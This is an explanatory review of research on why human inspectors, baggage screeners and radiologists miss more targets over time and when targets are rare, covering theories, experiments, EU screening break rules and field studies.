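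Drody and colleagues (2025), in *Inattention over time-on-task*, let people use other media while they worked. Over time, people used the media more and performed worse, but both changes were smaller among those who had received motivating instructions. These results and the effect of scores in Robison's experiment fit the opportunity-cost theory. The theory's weakness is that nobody can directly observe how a person weighs the task against the alternatives. Unless researchers measure in advance how much the person values those alternatives, the theory can explain almost any decline.

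### Learning how rare the targets are

James Deese suggested in 1955 that a watcher continually averages past events to predict what will happen next. In the 1970s Angus Craig built on this idea to explain the stricter criterion. He proposed that people start a watch expecting too many targets and report too many. As they learn the true rate, they report less often, until the number of reports roughly matches the number of targets, a pattern psychologists call probability matching.

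The inspector from the earlier example shows how large the effect could be. At first, the inspector makes 135 reports for 50 faults: 40 hits and 95 false alarms. If d′ stays at 2.12, the inspector can cut the total to 50 reports only by raising the criterion until about 28 are hits and 22 are false alarms. The hit rate then falls from 80 to about 55 per cent, although the inspector is as able and attentive as before.

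*The vigilance decrement* reports that Craig reanalysed 30 published studies in 1978 and found strong support for this adjustment as a major contributor to the stricter criterion. An earlier experiment by Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun also fits this explanation. People saw a row of six discs every two seconds and watched for rows in which one disc was slightly larger. Between 2 and 36 per cent of rows contained a target. The criterion became stricter over time, especially when targets were rarer, but d′ did not change.

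Probability matching does not easily explain the effects of rest. In Mackworth's experiment, half an hour off restored detection completely, though people learn nothing new during a rest about how often the pointer jumps. Probability matching also cannot explain lapses of attention. It predicts that false alarms will fall along with hits, but among Robison's students without scores, false alarms rose slightly while hits fell.

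### Working faster to save effort

Inspectors who search complex images often speed up as time passes, whereas people watching a clock slow down. Rubinstein proposed the dynamic-allocation resource theory in 2020 to account for this. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues explain in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (2023) that, under this theory, inspectors change how they work to save their resources before they run out, spending less time on each item and reporting fewer targets.

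Hits, false alarms and inspection time should therefore fall together, even if the inspector's ability does not change. Baggage screeners have shown this pattern in laboratory studies. At a working airport, however, Buser and colleagues found that screeners sped up in general but missed more only when the workload was high.

Speeding up need not reduce detection, and inspectors may speed up because of practice rather than to save effort. An inspector who has become faster through practice and has learned that targets are rare would produce much the same results as one who is conserving energy. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to test whether the inspector could still slow down and find the missed targets.

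### Hancock's objection to the experiments

Hancock (2013), in *In Search of Vigilance*, argues that most of this research starts from the wrong question and that the vigilance decrement is iatrogenic, a medical term for harm caused by treatment. In his view, the decrement occurs because other people make observers watch a poor display for longer than they would choose. He sees paying less attention as a sensible adjustment to bad conditions and blames the designers of the work for the misses.

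If so, the effect should weaken when people control their work and care about it. Some evidence supports this. Hemmerich and colleagues report that people do better on vigilance tasks when they set the pace themselves. They also cite a study of mammogram readers, who have chosen their profession and know what a miss could mean for a patient, in which the readers' ability to detect cancer did not decline with time on task.

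But the effect also occurs outside laboratories. It was first noticed among wartime radar crews, and Hemmerich and colleagues point to similar declines in military surveillance and among drivers of automated cars. Hancock could fairly reply that radar crews and drivers supervising automated cars are also doing imposed monitoring, but the claim would then be about a kind of work that many people do, rather than about artificial experiments.

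Experiments on animals suggest that people's resentment of instructions or boredom with them can't fully explain the decline. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 2019 study in which jumping spiders watched for targets for about 12 minutes. They detected 57 per cent of targets in roughly the first four minutes and 40 per cent in the last four. People's detection rate fell from about 80 to 70 per cent over the same time. Caffeine reduced the spiders' decline. The experimenters still decided what the spiders watched and for how long, so Hancock's point about imposed monitoring still applies.

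### Rest or variety

Suppose an inspector has been checking tiles for an hour and misses more cracks than at the start. If a mental resource has run low, a rest should help, and harder tiles would make things worse. If the work is too dull, harder or more varied tiles should help, while a rest would only delay the boredom. If the inspector has learned that cracks are rare, neither a rest nor a change of tiles should help much.

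Rest often helps, but this doesn't prove that a resource has recovered, because time away also relieves boredom and interrupts daydreaming. Variety is a better test because the theories make opposite predictions about its effect, though the results so far are mixed. LeDrew, Safati and Smilek (2026), in *Switching between a computer monitor and virtual reality*, note that researchers dispute the benefits of variety. In some experiments, more varied material slowed the decline but made overall performance worse.

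One experiment tested a change of surroundings. In it, 164 students pressed a key in time with a pulsing cube for two periods of about 11 minutes, using either an ordinary screen or a virtual-reality headset. After a break of at least a minute between the periods, about half the students switched devices. Mind wandering dropped by 22 points on a 100-point scale among those who switched and by 2 points among those who did not. But the students who switched did not recover their timing any better than the others.

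The switch reduced mind wandering without a matching gain in performance, which casts some doubt on the idea that mind wandering causes the decline. The comparison is imperfect because students' timing was worse with the headset from the start, and keeping time with a cube is a different task from finding rare targets. Still, an inspector may feel more attentive after a change of scene without working any more accurately.

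### Explanations that can hold together

Several of these papers belong to a collection on vigilance that *Frontiers in Cognition* published in 2025 and 2026. In the closing editorial, *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) conclude that no single theory accounts for the evidence and that future models should combine several causes. Klein and Feltmate also expect different explanations to apply at once, with their relative importance depending on the task.

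None of these explanations rules out the others. Learning the true rate of targets can explain a stricter criterion, and mind wandering can explain lapses. The opportunity-cost theory can explain why the mind wanders and why motivation helps. Inspectors who set their own pace may also speed up to save effort, as Rubinstein suggests. Hancock's argument about imposed work is compatible with all of these explanations.

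Other claims conflict. Warm and colleagues believe the supply of attention shrinks during a watch, while Thomson and colleagues assume it stays constant. A task that people find mentally exhausting is also hard to call undemanding, though it may still be monotonous. The glycogen proposal could reconcile depletion with motivation, but that would mean dropping the prediction that only rest will stop the fall.

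The case for depletion would be strongest where sensitivity really declines, because learning that targets are rare would not make them harder to distinguish. In Robison's study, the students who saw no scores seem to have had such a decline, since their hits fell and their false alarms rose slightly. But the students who saw a score every couple of minutes had almost no decline.

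## Why rare targets are missed more often

Craig explained the stricter criterion by supposing that people gradually learn during a watch how rare the targets are. Even without a long watch, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search displays somewhat like X-rayed bags. According to Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30 per cent when only one display in a hundred did.

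Unlike Mackworth's observers, people in this experiment could look for as long as they liked. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that experts who read screening images can too.

Fleck and Mitroff got much the same result two years later. Their participants looked for a tool among as many as 18 grey pictures of toys, birds, clothes and food. They missed 10 per cent of the tools when half the displays had one, 19 per cent at a prevalence of 10 per cent, and 31 per cent at 2 per cent. The program prompted them to take a break after every 200 searches. Half the participants began with the common targets and half with the rare ones, and the order made no systematic difference. If time on task had caused the extra misses, they should have increased in the later blocks, but they increased as the targets became rarer.

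### Screeners and radiologists

The low-prevalence effect also occurs in professional searchers. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues showed airport screeners five sets of X-rayed bags. Guns, knives and bombs were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners did better in the fourth set, even after working through the first three, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth.

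Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months they added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3 to 1 per cent. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 per cent in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

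Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. They argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the higher miss rate in the clinic, since radiologists should try harder when they believe a real patient is involved. Time on task is also an unlikely explanation, because radiologists missed fewer targets in the laboratory even though that session lasted about three hours.

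The false alarm rate was 20 per cent in the clinic and 27 per cent in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. The signal detection formulas give a criterion of about 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, so the radiologists were more reluctant to report cancer in the clinic. But the calculated d′ was also lower in the clinic (1.37 against 1.79), which a stricter criterion alone would not explain. The clinic figures pool 14 readers who probably had different criteria, and this can lower the calculated d′. Ending searches too soon can also lower it.

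Other medical experiments have found less evidence that low prevalence raises misses. Evans and colleagues cite a laboratory study by David Gur's group in which prevalence did not change radiologists' overall accuracy. A later analysis of the same data, however, found a change in their confidence ratings consistent with a shift in criterion. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no rise in misses at low prevalence, even among novices, and suggests that the task may have been too easy to show one.

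### The two-threshold model

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, proposed that prevalence affects two separate decisions. Suppose a screener is checking a bag of 12 objects, one at a time. If the evidence that an object is a weapon exceeds the screener's criterion, the screener reports it and ends the search. Otherwise, the screener moves on to another object.

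The screener also has to decide when to stop searching an item and call it clear. This point is called the quitting threshold, and the screener may reach it before looking at all 12 objects.

When weapons are rare, screeners' criterion for reporting one rises, so they can look straight at a weapon and take it for something harmless. Their quitting threshold also falls, so they can end the search before they have looked at the weapon at all.

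Modest changes can add up, as in this hypothetical example. Suppose that when weapons are common, the screener looks at 95 per cent of them before quitting and recognises 98 per cent of those. The screener then finds about 93 per cent of all weapons and misses about 7 per cent. If the two figures drop to 80 and 87.5 per cent when weapons are rare, the screener finds 70 per cent and misses 30 per cent, having never looked at 20 per cent of all weapons and wrongly rejected another 10 per cent.

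Wolfe and Van Wert found that the criterion and the time people took to answer "absent" changed with prevalence, while d′ and the time taken to find a target did not. They concluded that a model with only one overall criterion could not explain the results.

Eye-tracking studies provide more direct evidence because they can show whether a person looked at the target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects per search as targets become rarer. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) report that people often miss rare targets because they never look at them. When people do look at a rare target, they are more likely to reject it than if such targets were common. In radiology, *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* attributes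 more than a third of missed cancers to searches in which the radiologist never looked at the area around the cancer.

People seem to set their quitting threshold partly by how long their successful searches have taken. In *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, researchers secretly inserted targets into displays partway through a search. When this made people find targets sooner, they also gave up sooner on displays with no target, by more than three seconds in one condition, and looked at fewer items before quitting. An inspector whose recent finds have all been obvious might therefore stop too early to find a subtle fault.

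### Balancing errors and answering too fast

*False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* suggests one simpler explanation, that people try to make about as many misses as false alarms. This is equivalent to Craig's probability matching, because the number of reports equals the number of targets exactly when misses and false alarms are equal. If the inspector from the earlier example, with a d′ of 2.12, balanced the two errors, they would miss about 14 per cent of targets at a prevalence of 50 per cent and about 64 per cent at a prevalence of 1 per cent.

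In the 1,000 searches at 2 per cent prevalence, Fleck and Mitroff's participants each missed about six tools but raised, on average, less than one false alarm. People rarely confuse objects as different as a bird and a hammer, so a reluctance to report doubtful objects cannot explain many of those misses.

Fleck and Mitroff thought that people often saw the target but had already pressed the "absent" key out of habit. They gave half their participants a key to correct their previous answer. Before corrections, this group missed 8, 19 and 27 per cent of targets at high, medium and low prevalence. After corrections, the figures were 4, 10 and 10 per cent, and prevalence no longer had a significant effect. Nearly all the corrections were to misses.

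Slips of this kind probably matter in fast searches like these, which took less than three seconds on average. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that such slips explain misses by radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe also reported in 2009 that people still often miss some types of rare target even with a correction key.

If people miss rare targets only because they stop searching too soon, slowing them down should help. Wolfe's group penalised very fast answers with "speeding tickets", but misses remained fairly high. This supports the idea that the criterion also matters, although Fleck and Mitroff object that people may have delayed their search instead of searching for longer.

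### The 2026 meta-analysis

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between a target prevalence of 1 to 30 per cent and one of 40 to 60 per cent in the same kind of search. They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations.

The criterion was stricter when targets were rare (g = −1.80, 95 per cent confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). For d′, g was 0.13, and the interval included zero. Caruso and colleagues also estimated that a new study's g for the criterion would probably fall between −3.50 and −0.10. Nearly every new study should therefore find a stricter criterion, but the size of the shift could vary enormously.

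The average shift may be overestimated. Small studies reported bigger shifts than large ones, which can happen when researchers publish striking results but not weak ones. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the studies are a likelier reason. They also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified, because the published papers lacked the necessary data. Unpublished results probably would not reverse an effect this large, but they could well shrink it.

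Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices, and neither the type of image nor a time limit made a reliable difference. Larger gaps in prevalence went with larger shifts. The shift was also larger, by about 0.97, when people learned after every search whether they had been right. These were the only two significant results among 24 tests, and about one would be expected by chance, so the feedback result would be weak evidence without other support.

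Most of the studies set low prevalence between 2 and 5 per cent, and few went below 1 per cent, where much real screening takes place. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of searches from a smartphone game, Airport Scanner, to study much rarer targets. Players found 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. These frequencies are for particular items, and a bag was much more likely to contain some illegal item than any particular one. So an inspector who finds faults regularly may still miss a kind of fault that hardly ever occurs. Players had less practice at recognising the rarest items, which may account for part of the gap.

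### Feedback and a widening idea of the target

When targets become rarer, people can also start to count more things as targets. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, blue dots became less common for some students, who then began to call dots blue that they would earlier have called purple. Neither warning people that blue dots would become rarer nor paying them to be consistent prevented this.

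The same thing happened with threatening faces and with written material. People acting as an ethics board judged 240 research proposals, and they rejected more of the ambiguous ones when clearly unethical proposals became rarer. This task may be closer to document review than a search for hidden tools is.

Levari and colleagues gave no feedback in their earlier study. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) had people judge whether dots were blue or purple, with and without feedback. After the first 200 dots, the share of blue dots dropped from 50 to 10 per cent. People then called fewer dots blue when they had feedback, as in the low-prevalence effect, and more when they had none. Their d′, a measure of how well they could tell the two colours apart, hardly changed in either case.

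Lyu and colleagues suggest that people try to behave consistently, but the information they have depends on whether they get feedback. Without feedback, they can notice only that they are saying "no" more often, and they may compensate by saying "yes" to doubtful cases. With feedback, they can see that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, and they become more cautious about saying "yes".

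In searches, removing feedback sometimes weakens the low-prevalence effect without reversing it. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on spotting road hazards and abnormal blood cells in which people became more reluctant to report rare targets only when they received feedback. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) compared prevalences of 80 and 20 per cent. With feedback, people missed more of the rarer targets. Without it, misses did not reliably change, but false alarms rose.

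Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback either, yet their participants missed rare targets at three times the rate of common ones, probably because the screen showed the prevalence before every set of 200 searches. Feedback may matter mainly because it shows people how rare the targets are, in which case it would make little difference to people who already know. Radiologists know that few screening mammograms show cancer, so withholding feedback would probably not lower their miss rate.

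People's beliefs about their own errors can also shift the criterion. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, had students look for cancers in mammograms at a prevalence of 4 per cent. After each block, some were falsely told that they were missing about 40 per cent of the cancers and that most people missed 20 per cent. They then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, and d′ did not change significantly.

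### How much is due to mind wandering

Long runs of displays without a target are boring, and Dewis and colleagues asked whether people miss rare targets because their minds wander. They analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays online for a T among Ls. Targets appeared in 10 per cent of displays for 27 people and in half of displays for the other 33. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had just been thinking about the search or about something else. Nobody received feedback on their answers.

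Dewis and colleagues found that people missed more targets when targets were rare, and were less accurate when their minds were wandering. They compared models that predicted accuracy from target prevalence, mind wandering or both. Mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect in the majority of these analyses, and adding prevalence to a model that already included mind wandering often did not improve the predictions.

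The study's design weakens this result. Each person searched at only one prevalence, and the models gave each person a separate baseline for accuracy. Those baselines can account for much of the difference between the two groups, so a model may fit well without including prevalence even if prevalence matters. The best-fitting model for displays with a target included no effect of prevalence on mind wandering either, which fits poorly with the idea that rarity causes boredom and boredom causes misses. The leading models were also too close to separate on one of the two measures used to compare them.

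The link between rarity and mind wandering was uneven. People in the low-prevalence group reported more mind wandering after displays that contained a target, but there was no clear difference after empty displays, which made up 90 per cent of their searches. This may be because participants were asked about mind wandering after they had given their answer. Fleck and Mitroff's participants often realised at once that they had missed something, even without feedback, and someone who realises this might be readier to say that their mind had been elsewhere.

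Mind wandering made people slower to answer "absent", whereas low prevalence made them faster. Mind wandering therefore can't explain why people stop searching sooner when targets are rare, which is half of the two-threshold model.

Dewis and colleagues draw a more cautious conclusion than their title suggests. They think rarity increases mind wandering and also affects performance directly. They suspect they underestimated the role of mind wandering, because being asked about it so often may have brought people's attention back to the task. They also note that a hidden weapon is much harder to spot than a T, so the balance between the two effects could be different in real searches. An experiment that changed the amount of mind wandering while keeping prevalence the same would be a better test.

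### The share missed and the number missed

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, but they can still miss fewer targets overall. At the miss rates found in the 2005 experiment, people viewing 1,000 displays at 50 per cent prevalence would miss 7 per cent of the 500 targets, or 35. At 1 per cent prevalence, they would miss 30 per cent of the 10 targets, or 3. The other experiments show the same pattern when scaled to 1,000 items.

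| Experiment | Prevalence | Targets per 1,000 items | Share missed | Number missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner | 50% | 500 | 7% | 35 |
| | 1% | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | 50% | 500 | 10% | 50 |
| | 10% | 100 | 19% | 19 |
| | 2% | 20 | 31% | about 6 |
| Evans and colleagues | 50% | 500 | 12% | 60 |
| | 1% | 10 | 30% | 3 |

The number of missed targets matters to whoever receives the items after inspection. Ignoring false alarms, about one in 15 of the displays that people passed in the 2005 experiment would contain a target at high prevalence, compared with about one in 330 at low prevalence. A factory that cuts its fault rate from 50 to 1 per cent will ship fewer faulty parts even if its inspectors miss a larger share of them. If they missed every fault at the 1 per cent rate, they would let through 10 faulty parts per 1,000, compared with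 35 before.

The share of targets missed is needed to judge how well an inspection works. It is also a smuggler's chance of getting a weapon through, which rises from 7 to 30 per cent when other smugglers are rare. Managers also need it to estimate how many faults there were to begin with. If inspectors find 7 faults in 1,000 items and miss 30 per cent, there were 10 faults, but a manager who assumes they miss 7 per cent will estimate about 7.5.

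A manager who tests inspectors on a batch in which half the items are faulty could easily underestimate how many faults they will miss in normal work. If they miss 7 per cent of the faults in the test, and 1 per cent of items are faulty in normal work, the manager would expect them to miss 0.7 faults per 1,000 items. Because inspectors miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, the actual number would be 3 per 1,000, which is 2,300 more missed faults per million items.

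Extra caution about reporting a target also reduces false alarms, and Evans and colleagues think it is usually sensible to be slow to report something very rare. At their study's error rates, if 10 out of 1,000 women had cancer, radiologists reading as they did in the clinic would miss about 1.8 more cancers than if they read as they did in the laboratory. If the difference in false alarms is real, they would also recall about 69 fewer healthy women for further tests.

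## Time limits and accuracy in airport baggage screening

Airport screeners look for rare targets in long runs of images, and European law limits how long they can do so without a break. A screener examines X-ray images of passengers' bags one at a time, and either lets each bag through or sends it for a manual search. The many prohibited items include guns, knives, home-made bombs and liquids, which often overlap with ordinary belongings in the image. *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals* reports an average inspection time of 3 to 5 seconds per image at busy checkpoints. Screeners can change how an image looks or ask a colleague about a doubtful object. Passenger Terminal Today describes a study in which researchers observed 39 screeners at an Australian airport doing both.

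### The 20-minute rule

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (European Commission, 2015), people who screen cabin baggage by X-ray should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then spend at least 10 minutes away from them. The rule applies only when images arrive without interruption. Screeners do not have to rest during those 10 minutes, and they often switch to another task at the checkpoint, such as searching bags by hand.

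Two recent amendments did not change the limit. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) changed how screeners qualify, among other things, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) dealt with matters such as sniffer dogs and airport supplies. The UK kept its own copy of the 2015 regulation after leaving the EU. According to the Department for Transport, a 2026 instrument revokes what remains of that copy. Any British limit will therefore have to come from other rules.

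The 20-minute limit does not seem to come from research on baggage. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, write that it has no clear empirical basis. In their later field study, Buser and colleagues suggest that regulators took the limit from vigilance research, but their only source is a conversation with an airport security expert. The limit is at least plausible, since Teichner found that half the usual fall in detection came within 15 minutes.

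Teichner's studies, though, used simple targets, many of them very brief. A bag usually stays on the screen until the screener decides about it, so a moment's inattention need not cause a miss. Screeners must also judge every bag, and some prohibited items, such as liquids, turn up fairly often.

### Threat image projection

Real weapons are too rare at checkpoints to calculate a screener's hit rate from them, and a weapon that gets through usually leaves no record. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a real passenger's bag. Airports can calculate a hit rate from these inserted images, and the system tells screeners afterwards whether they found or missed each one. About 1 to 4 per cent of bag images include an inserted weapon, according to Buser's doctoral thesis, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray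 Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (2023).

Projection also makes targets less rare, which should reduce the low-prevalence effect. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* points out that projection also gives screeners feedback they would otherwise lack, because real threats hardly ever occur.

One session provides little data on one screener. If 3 per cent of images contain a planted weapon and the screener sees five images a minute, a 20-minute session includes about three planted weapons. Buser estimates that about 100 are needed to measure one person's hit rate with reasonable reliability. Researchers who use planted weapons to study time on task therefore have to pool many sessions.

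Buser checked whether threat image projection predicts the detection of real objects by comparing its results with covert tests at one airport, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items past the screeners. Across 1,194 tests involving 474 screeners, those who found more projected weapons also found more smuggled items. On average, screeners found about 80 per cent of the smuggled items but a larger share of the projected weapons, so threat image projection probably overstates how well they detect real threats. Buser also cites research in which about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic, which may help screeners recognise them.

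A more serious problem for research is that airport data lack a false alarm rate, so the cause of any fall in hits is unclear. Airports can record how many bags a screener rejects, but some of those bags do contain prohibited items, such as a knife or a bottle of water.

### Laboratory sessions of one to four hours

Laboratory experiments can measure false alarms. In *Temporal Effects in a Security Inspection Task* (2007), Ghylin, Drury and colleagues analysed data from 66 working screeners. The screeners searched simulated images of carry-on bags without breaks for four hours or until they had seen 1,000 images. Hits and false alarms both fell over the session, but sensitivity, measured by A′ (an alternative to d′), did not change.

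The screeners also answered faster, whether or not they reported a weapon. A model that Ghylin and colleagues fitted to the response times suggested that screeners were spending less time actively searching each image. That could lower both rates even without a stricter criterion.

This experiment cannot test the 20-minute rule, because the researchers had only hourly results. The fall in hits was not statistically significant until the third hour, although false alarms and response times had already dropped by the second. The published rates do not show how large the fall was, because Ghylin and colleagues rescaled them for security reasons.

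In their 2020 experiment, Buser and colleagues tested the rule more directly. Seventy-one professional screeners inspected bags for an hour, some with a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes and the others without stopping. They did this twice, a few weeks apart, once with a weapon in half the bags and once with a weapon in one bag in eight.

Accuracy did not fall over the hour in either group, and breaks did not affect it, although screeners who worked without them reported more distress. The screeners' criterion for reporting a weapon shifted during about the first 20 minutes, then stayed steady. They became more willing to report a weapon when weapons were common and less willing when they were rarer. The researchers had told screeners how common weapons would be, but the screeners seem to have adjusted only after experiencing it. This resembles the learning that Craig proposed to explain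 the stricter criterion in long watches.

Buser and colleagues based these conclusions on d<sub>a</sub>, a measure related to d′ that allows the two evidence curves to differ in width. They did not rely on d′ because it came out higher when weapons were rarer, and they thought it implausible that screeners had become better at detecting them. Their estimate implies that the evidence from bags with weapons varied about one and a half times as much as the evidence from harmless bags.

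The experiment could easily have missed a small decline. Only the first 24 images in each five-minute block counted towards the accuracy scores. In the session with fewer weapons, that leaves about 12 weapons per screener in each 20-minute period, too few to reliably detect a drop of one or two percentage points. The screeners also knew that no aircraft was at risk.

Buser and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues in which novices did an hour of simulated screening. One group took 10-minute breaks every 20 minutes, another took 5-minute breaks, and a third chose when to take breaks. All three groups performed similarly.

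### Screeners at work

In 2016 Meuter and Lacherez published an analysis of threat image projection data from an airport where sessions lasted up to 30 minutes. They divided the sessions by event rate, which studies of baggage screening often call task load, at 5.4 images a minute. The hit rate stayed steady in sessions below that rate, but Buser and colleagues report that in sessions above it, hits fell from 94 per cent to 92 per cent after 20 minutes and 87 per cent after 30. The share of weapons missed more than doubled, from 6 to 13 per cent, and most of the rise came after 20 minutes, when the European rule requires a change of task. Buser's thesis gives the drop as only 2 percentage points, which matches the figure for 20 minutes but not for 30.

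Buser and colleagues then ran a four-month field study, published in 2023. They randomly divided screeners at an international airport into two groups and kept those who completed at least eight sessions. This left 22 people who could screen for up to 60 minutes and 19 controls who continued to change tasks after about 20 minutes. Both groups worked in a quiet room away from the passengers and had at most 20 seconds to decide about each image. The screeners analysed 436,512 images in 2,376 sessions.

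In the group with longer sessions, the hit rate fell over time when the load was high, but did not fall significantly when the load was low or average. At every level of load, screeners made faster decisions and rejected fewer bags as a session went on. Rubinstein's dynamic-allocation theory predicts this pattern. The pattern is also evidence against boredom as the main cause of the misses, because boredom should lower the hit rate most when few bags arrive.

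The article misprints its main result. The text gives the interaction between time and load as +0.140, which would mean that hits held up better over time at high load. But the table's odds ratio of 0.869 corresponds to −0.140, and the graph and discussion also show hits falling at high load. Buser's thesis repeats the positive number.

The odds ratios in the table can be converted into approximate hit rates for a typical screener around midday. Here, "earlier" and "later" mean one standard deviation before and after the average time on task, and "low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above the average load.

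| Load | Hit rate earlier in a session | Hit rate later in a session |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 87% | 88% |
| Average | 87% | 85% |
| High | 87% | 81% |

The small changes at low and average load could be due to chance. At high load, the share of weapons missed rose from about 13 to 19 per cent, an increase large enough to matter.

The two groups had nearly the same overall hit rate, 85.5 per cent in the group with longer sessions and 85.7 per cent among the controls. But with only 41 people, the study could have missed a true difference of about four percentage points in either direction.

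The results are also weaker evidence about a full hour of screening than the 60-minute limit suggests. Screeners could stop early if they felt tired or could not concentrate, and their sessions averaged about 35 minutes. The data from late in the hour therefore come from people who felt able to continue and had not been called away. Screeners required to stay for the full hour might do worse, but the study did not test this. The bias may be modest, because screeners said that stopping early was their own choice in only 129 of the 436 sessions for which they gave a reason.

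The freedom to stop may also have made the work more pleasant. The group with longer sessions felt more engaged than the controls and reported no more distress. Fifteen of them answered a survey at the end. On average, they said that screening became difficult after about 39 minutes and that the ideal session length was about 32 minutes.

In *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024) analysed a far larger dataset of 642,035 projected weapons, shown to 1,482 screeners at a European airport over two years in sessions of 5 to 25 minutes. Unlike the 2023 study, theirs found that hits fell over time in general, and somewhat faster when the load was high.

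By the same conversion from odds ratios, detection fell by only about 0.6 percentage points at average load and 0.8 at high load, though this was over a shorter period than in the 2023 study. Even this small drop is statistically significant because there were so many observations. So detection probably starts to decline within the legal 20 minutes, but by too little to show up in smaller studies.

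The screeners in this study worked both in a remote room and at the checkpoint, beside the noisy conveyor belts. They missed 13.1 per cent of projected weapons at the checkpoint and about 1.1 percentage points fewer in the remote room, but their hit rate fell just as much over time in both places. As sessions went on, screeners spent less time on the bags in which they missed a weapon, while the time they took to find one hardly changed. This pattern is consistent with screeners giving up on bags sooner.

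### Load and duration

Together, the field studies suggest that an extra 10 or 20 minutes of screening reduces accuracy only slightly when bags arrive at a moderate pace, but more when they arrive quickly. A time limit is therefore a crude safeguard, because the same limit applies at either pace as long as the flow is uninterrupted. In 20 minutes, a screener sees 60 bags at three a minute and 160 at eight a minute.

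The evidence for a longer limit is still fairly narrow. CASRA (2023), a security research body whose chairman, Adrian Schwaninger, co-wrote the field study, considers 30 to 40 minutes feasible if screeners can stop when their concentration wanes. Buser and colleagues want other airports to repeat the study in remote rooms before anyone tries longer sessions at checkpoints. Latscha's data came from flat X-ray images, but *Time on task effects during interactive visual search* (Godwin, Liversedge and colleagues, 2024) describes a worldwide move to three-dimensional images that screeners can rotate.

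A limit on pace might not improve detection much either. At the airport in the 2023 study, only 15 per cent of images were screened at a high load. Differences between screeners explained more than five times as much of the variation in hits as time on task, load, time of day and date combined. Latscha and colleagues also found that individual differences mattered more than time or load, and they expect better selection and training to raise the hit rate more than moving screening to remote rooms would.

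It is also unclear to what extent high load causes the misses. These studies measured load as the number of images a screener analysed per minute, which depends on both the queue and how fast the screener chooses to work. A screener who hurries through a steady queue will have a high load by this measure and may miss more weapons because of hurrying. To separate the effect of the queue from that of the screener's chosen pace, an airport would have to vary the supply of images at random and compare hit rates.

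## Radiologists' accuracy over reading sessions and whole shifts

Unlike most airport screeners, radiologists who read screening mammograms can spend as long as they like on each woman's images and stop when they choose. Their work also leaves better records. If a reader recalls a woman for further tests, those tests usually show whether she has cancer, and cancer registries later reveal many of the tumours that readers missed. Researchers can therefore study both hits and false alarms in ordinary practice, though the effects of a whole shift are harder to measure than those of a single reading session.

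### Two hundred women without a break

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed a year of decisions by 360 readers at 46 English screening centres. The readers were radiologists and other specialists, each of whom must examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year. For each of the 1,069,566 women, the researchers counted how many other women's mammograms the reader had examined since last pausing for 20 minutes or more. They tracked this count up to 200, which takes two hours at the median pace of 36 seconds per woman.

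Readers recalled fewer women as a session went on, but they did not find significantly fewer cancers. The recall rate was 4.66 per cent at the start, 3.99 per cent by the 40th woman, 3.69 per cent by the 100th and 3.24 per cent by the 200th. The average time per woman fell from 73.7 to 55.1 seconds. In a programme that screens 2 million women a year, the difference between the first and last recall rates would be 28,400 recalls.

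Readers recalled about 5 per cent of women when they began the day's reading. The rate fell as they read, rose to somewhat below its starting level after a short break, and then fell again at a similar speed.

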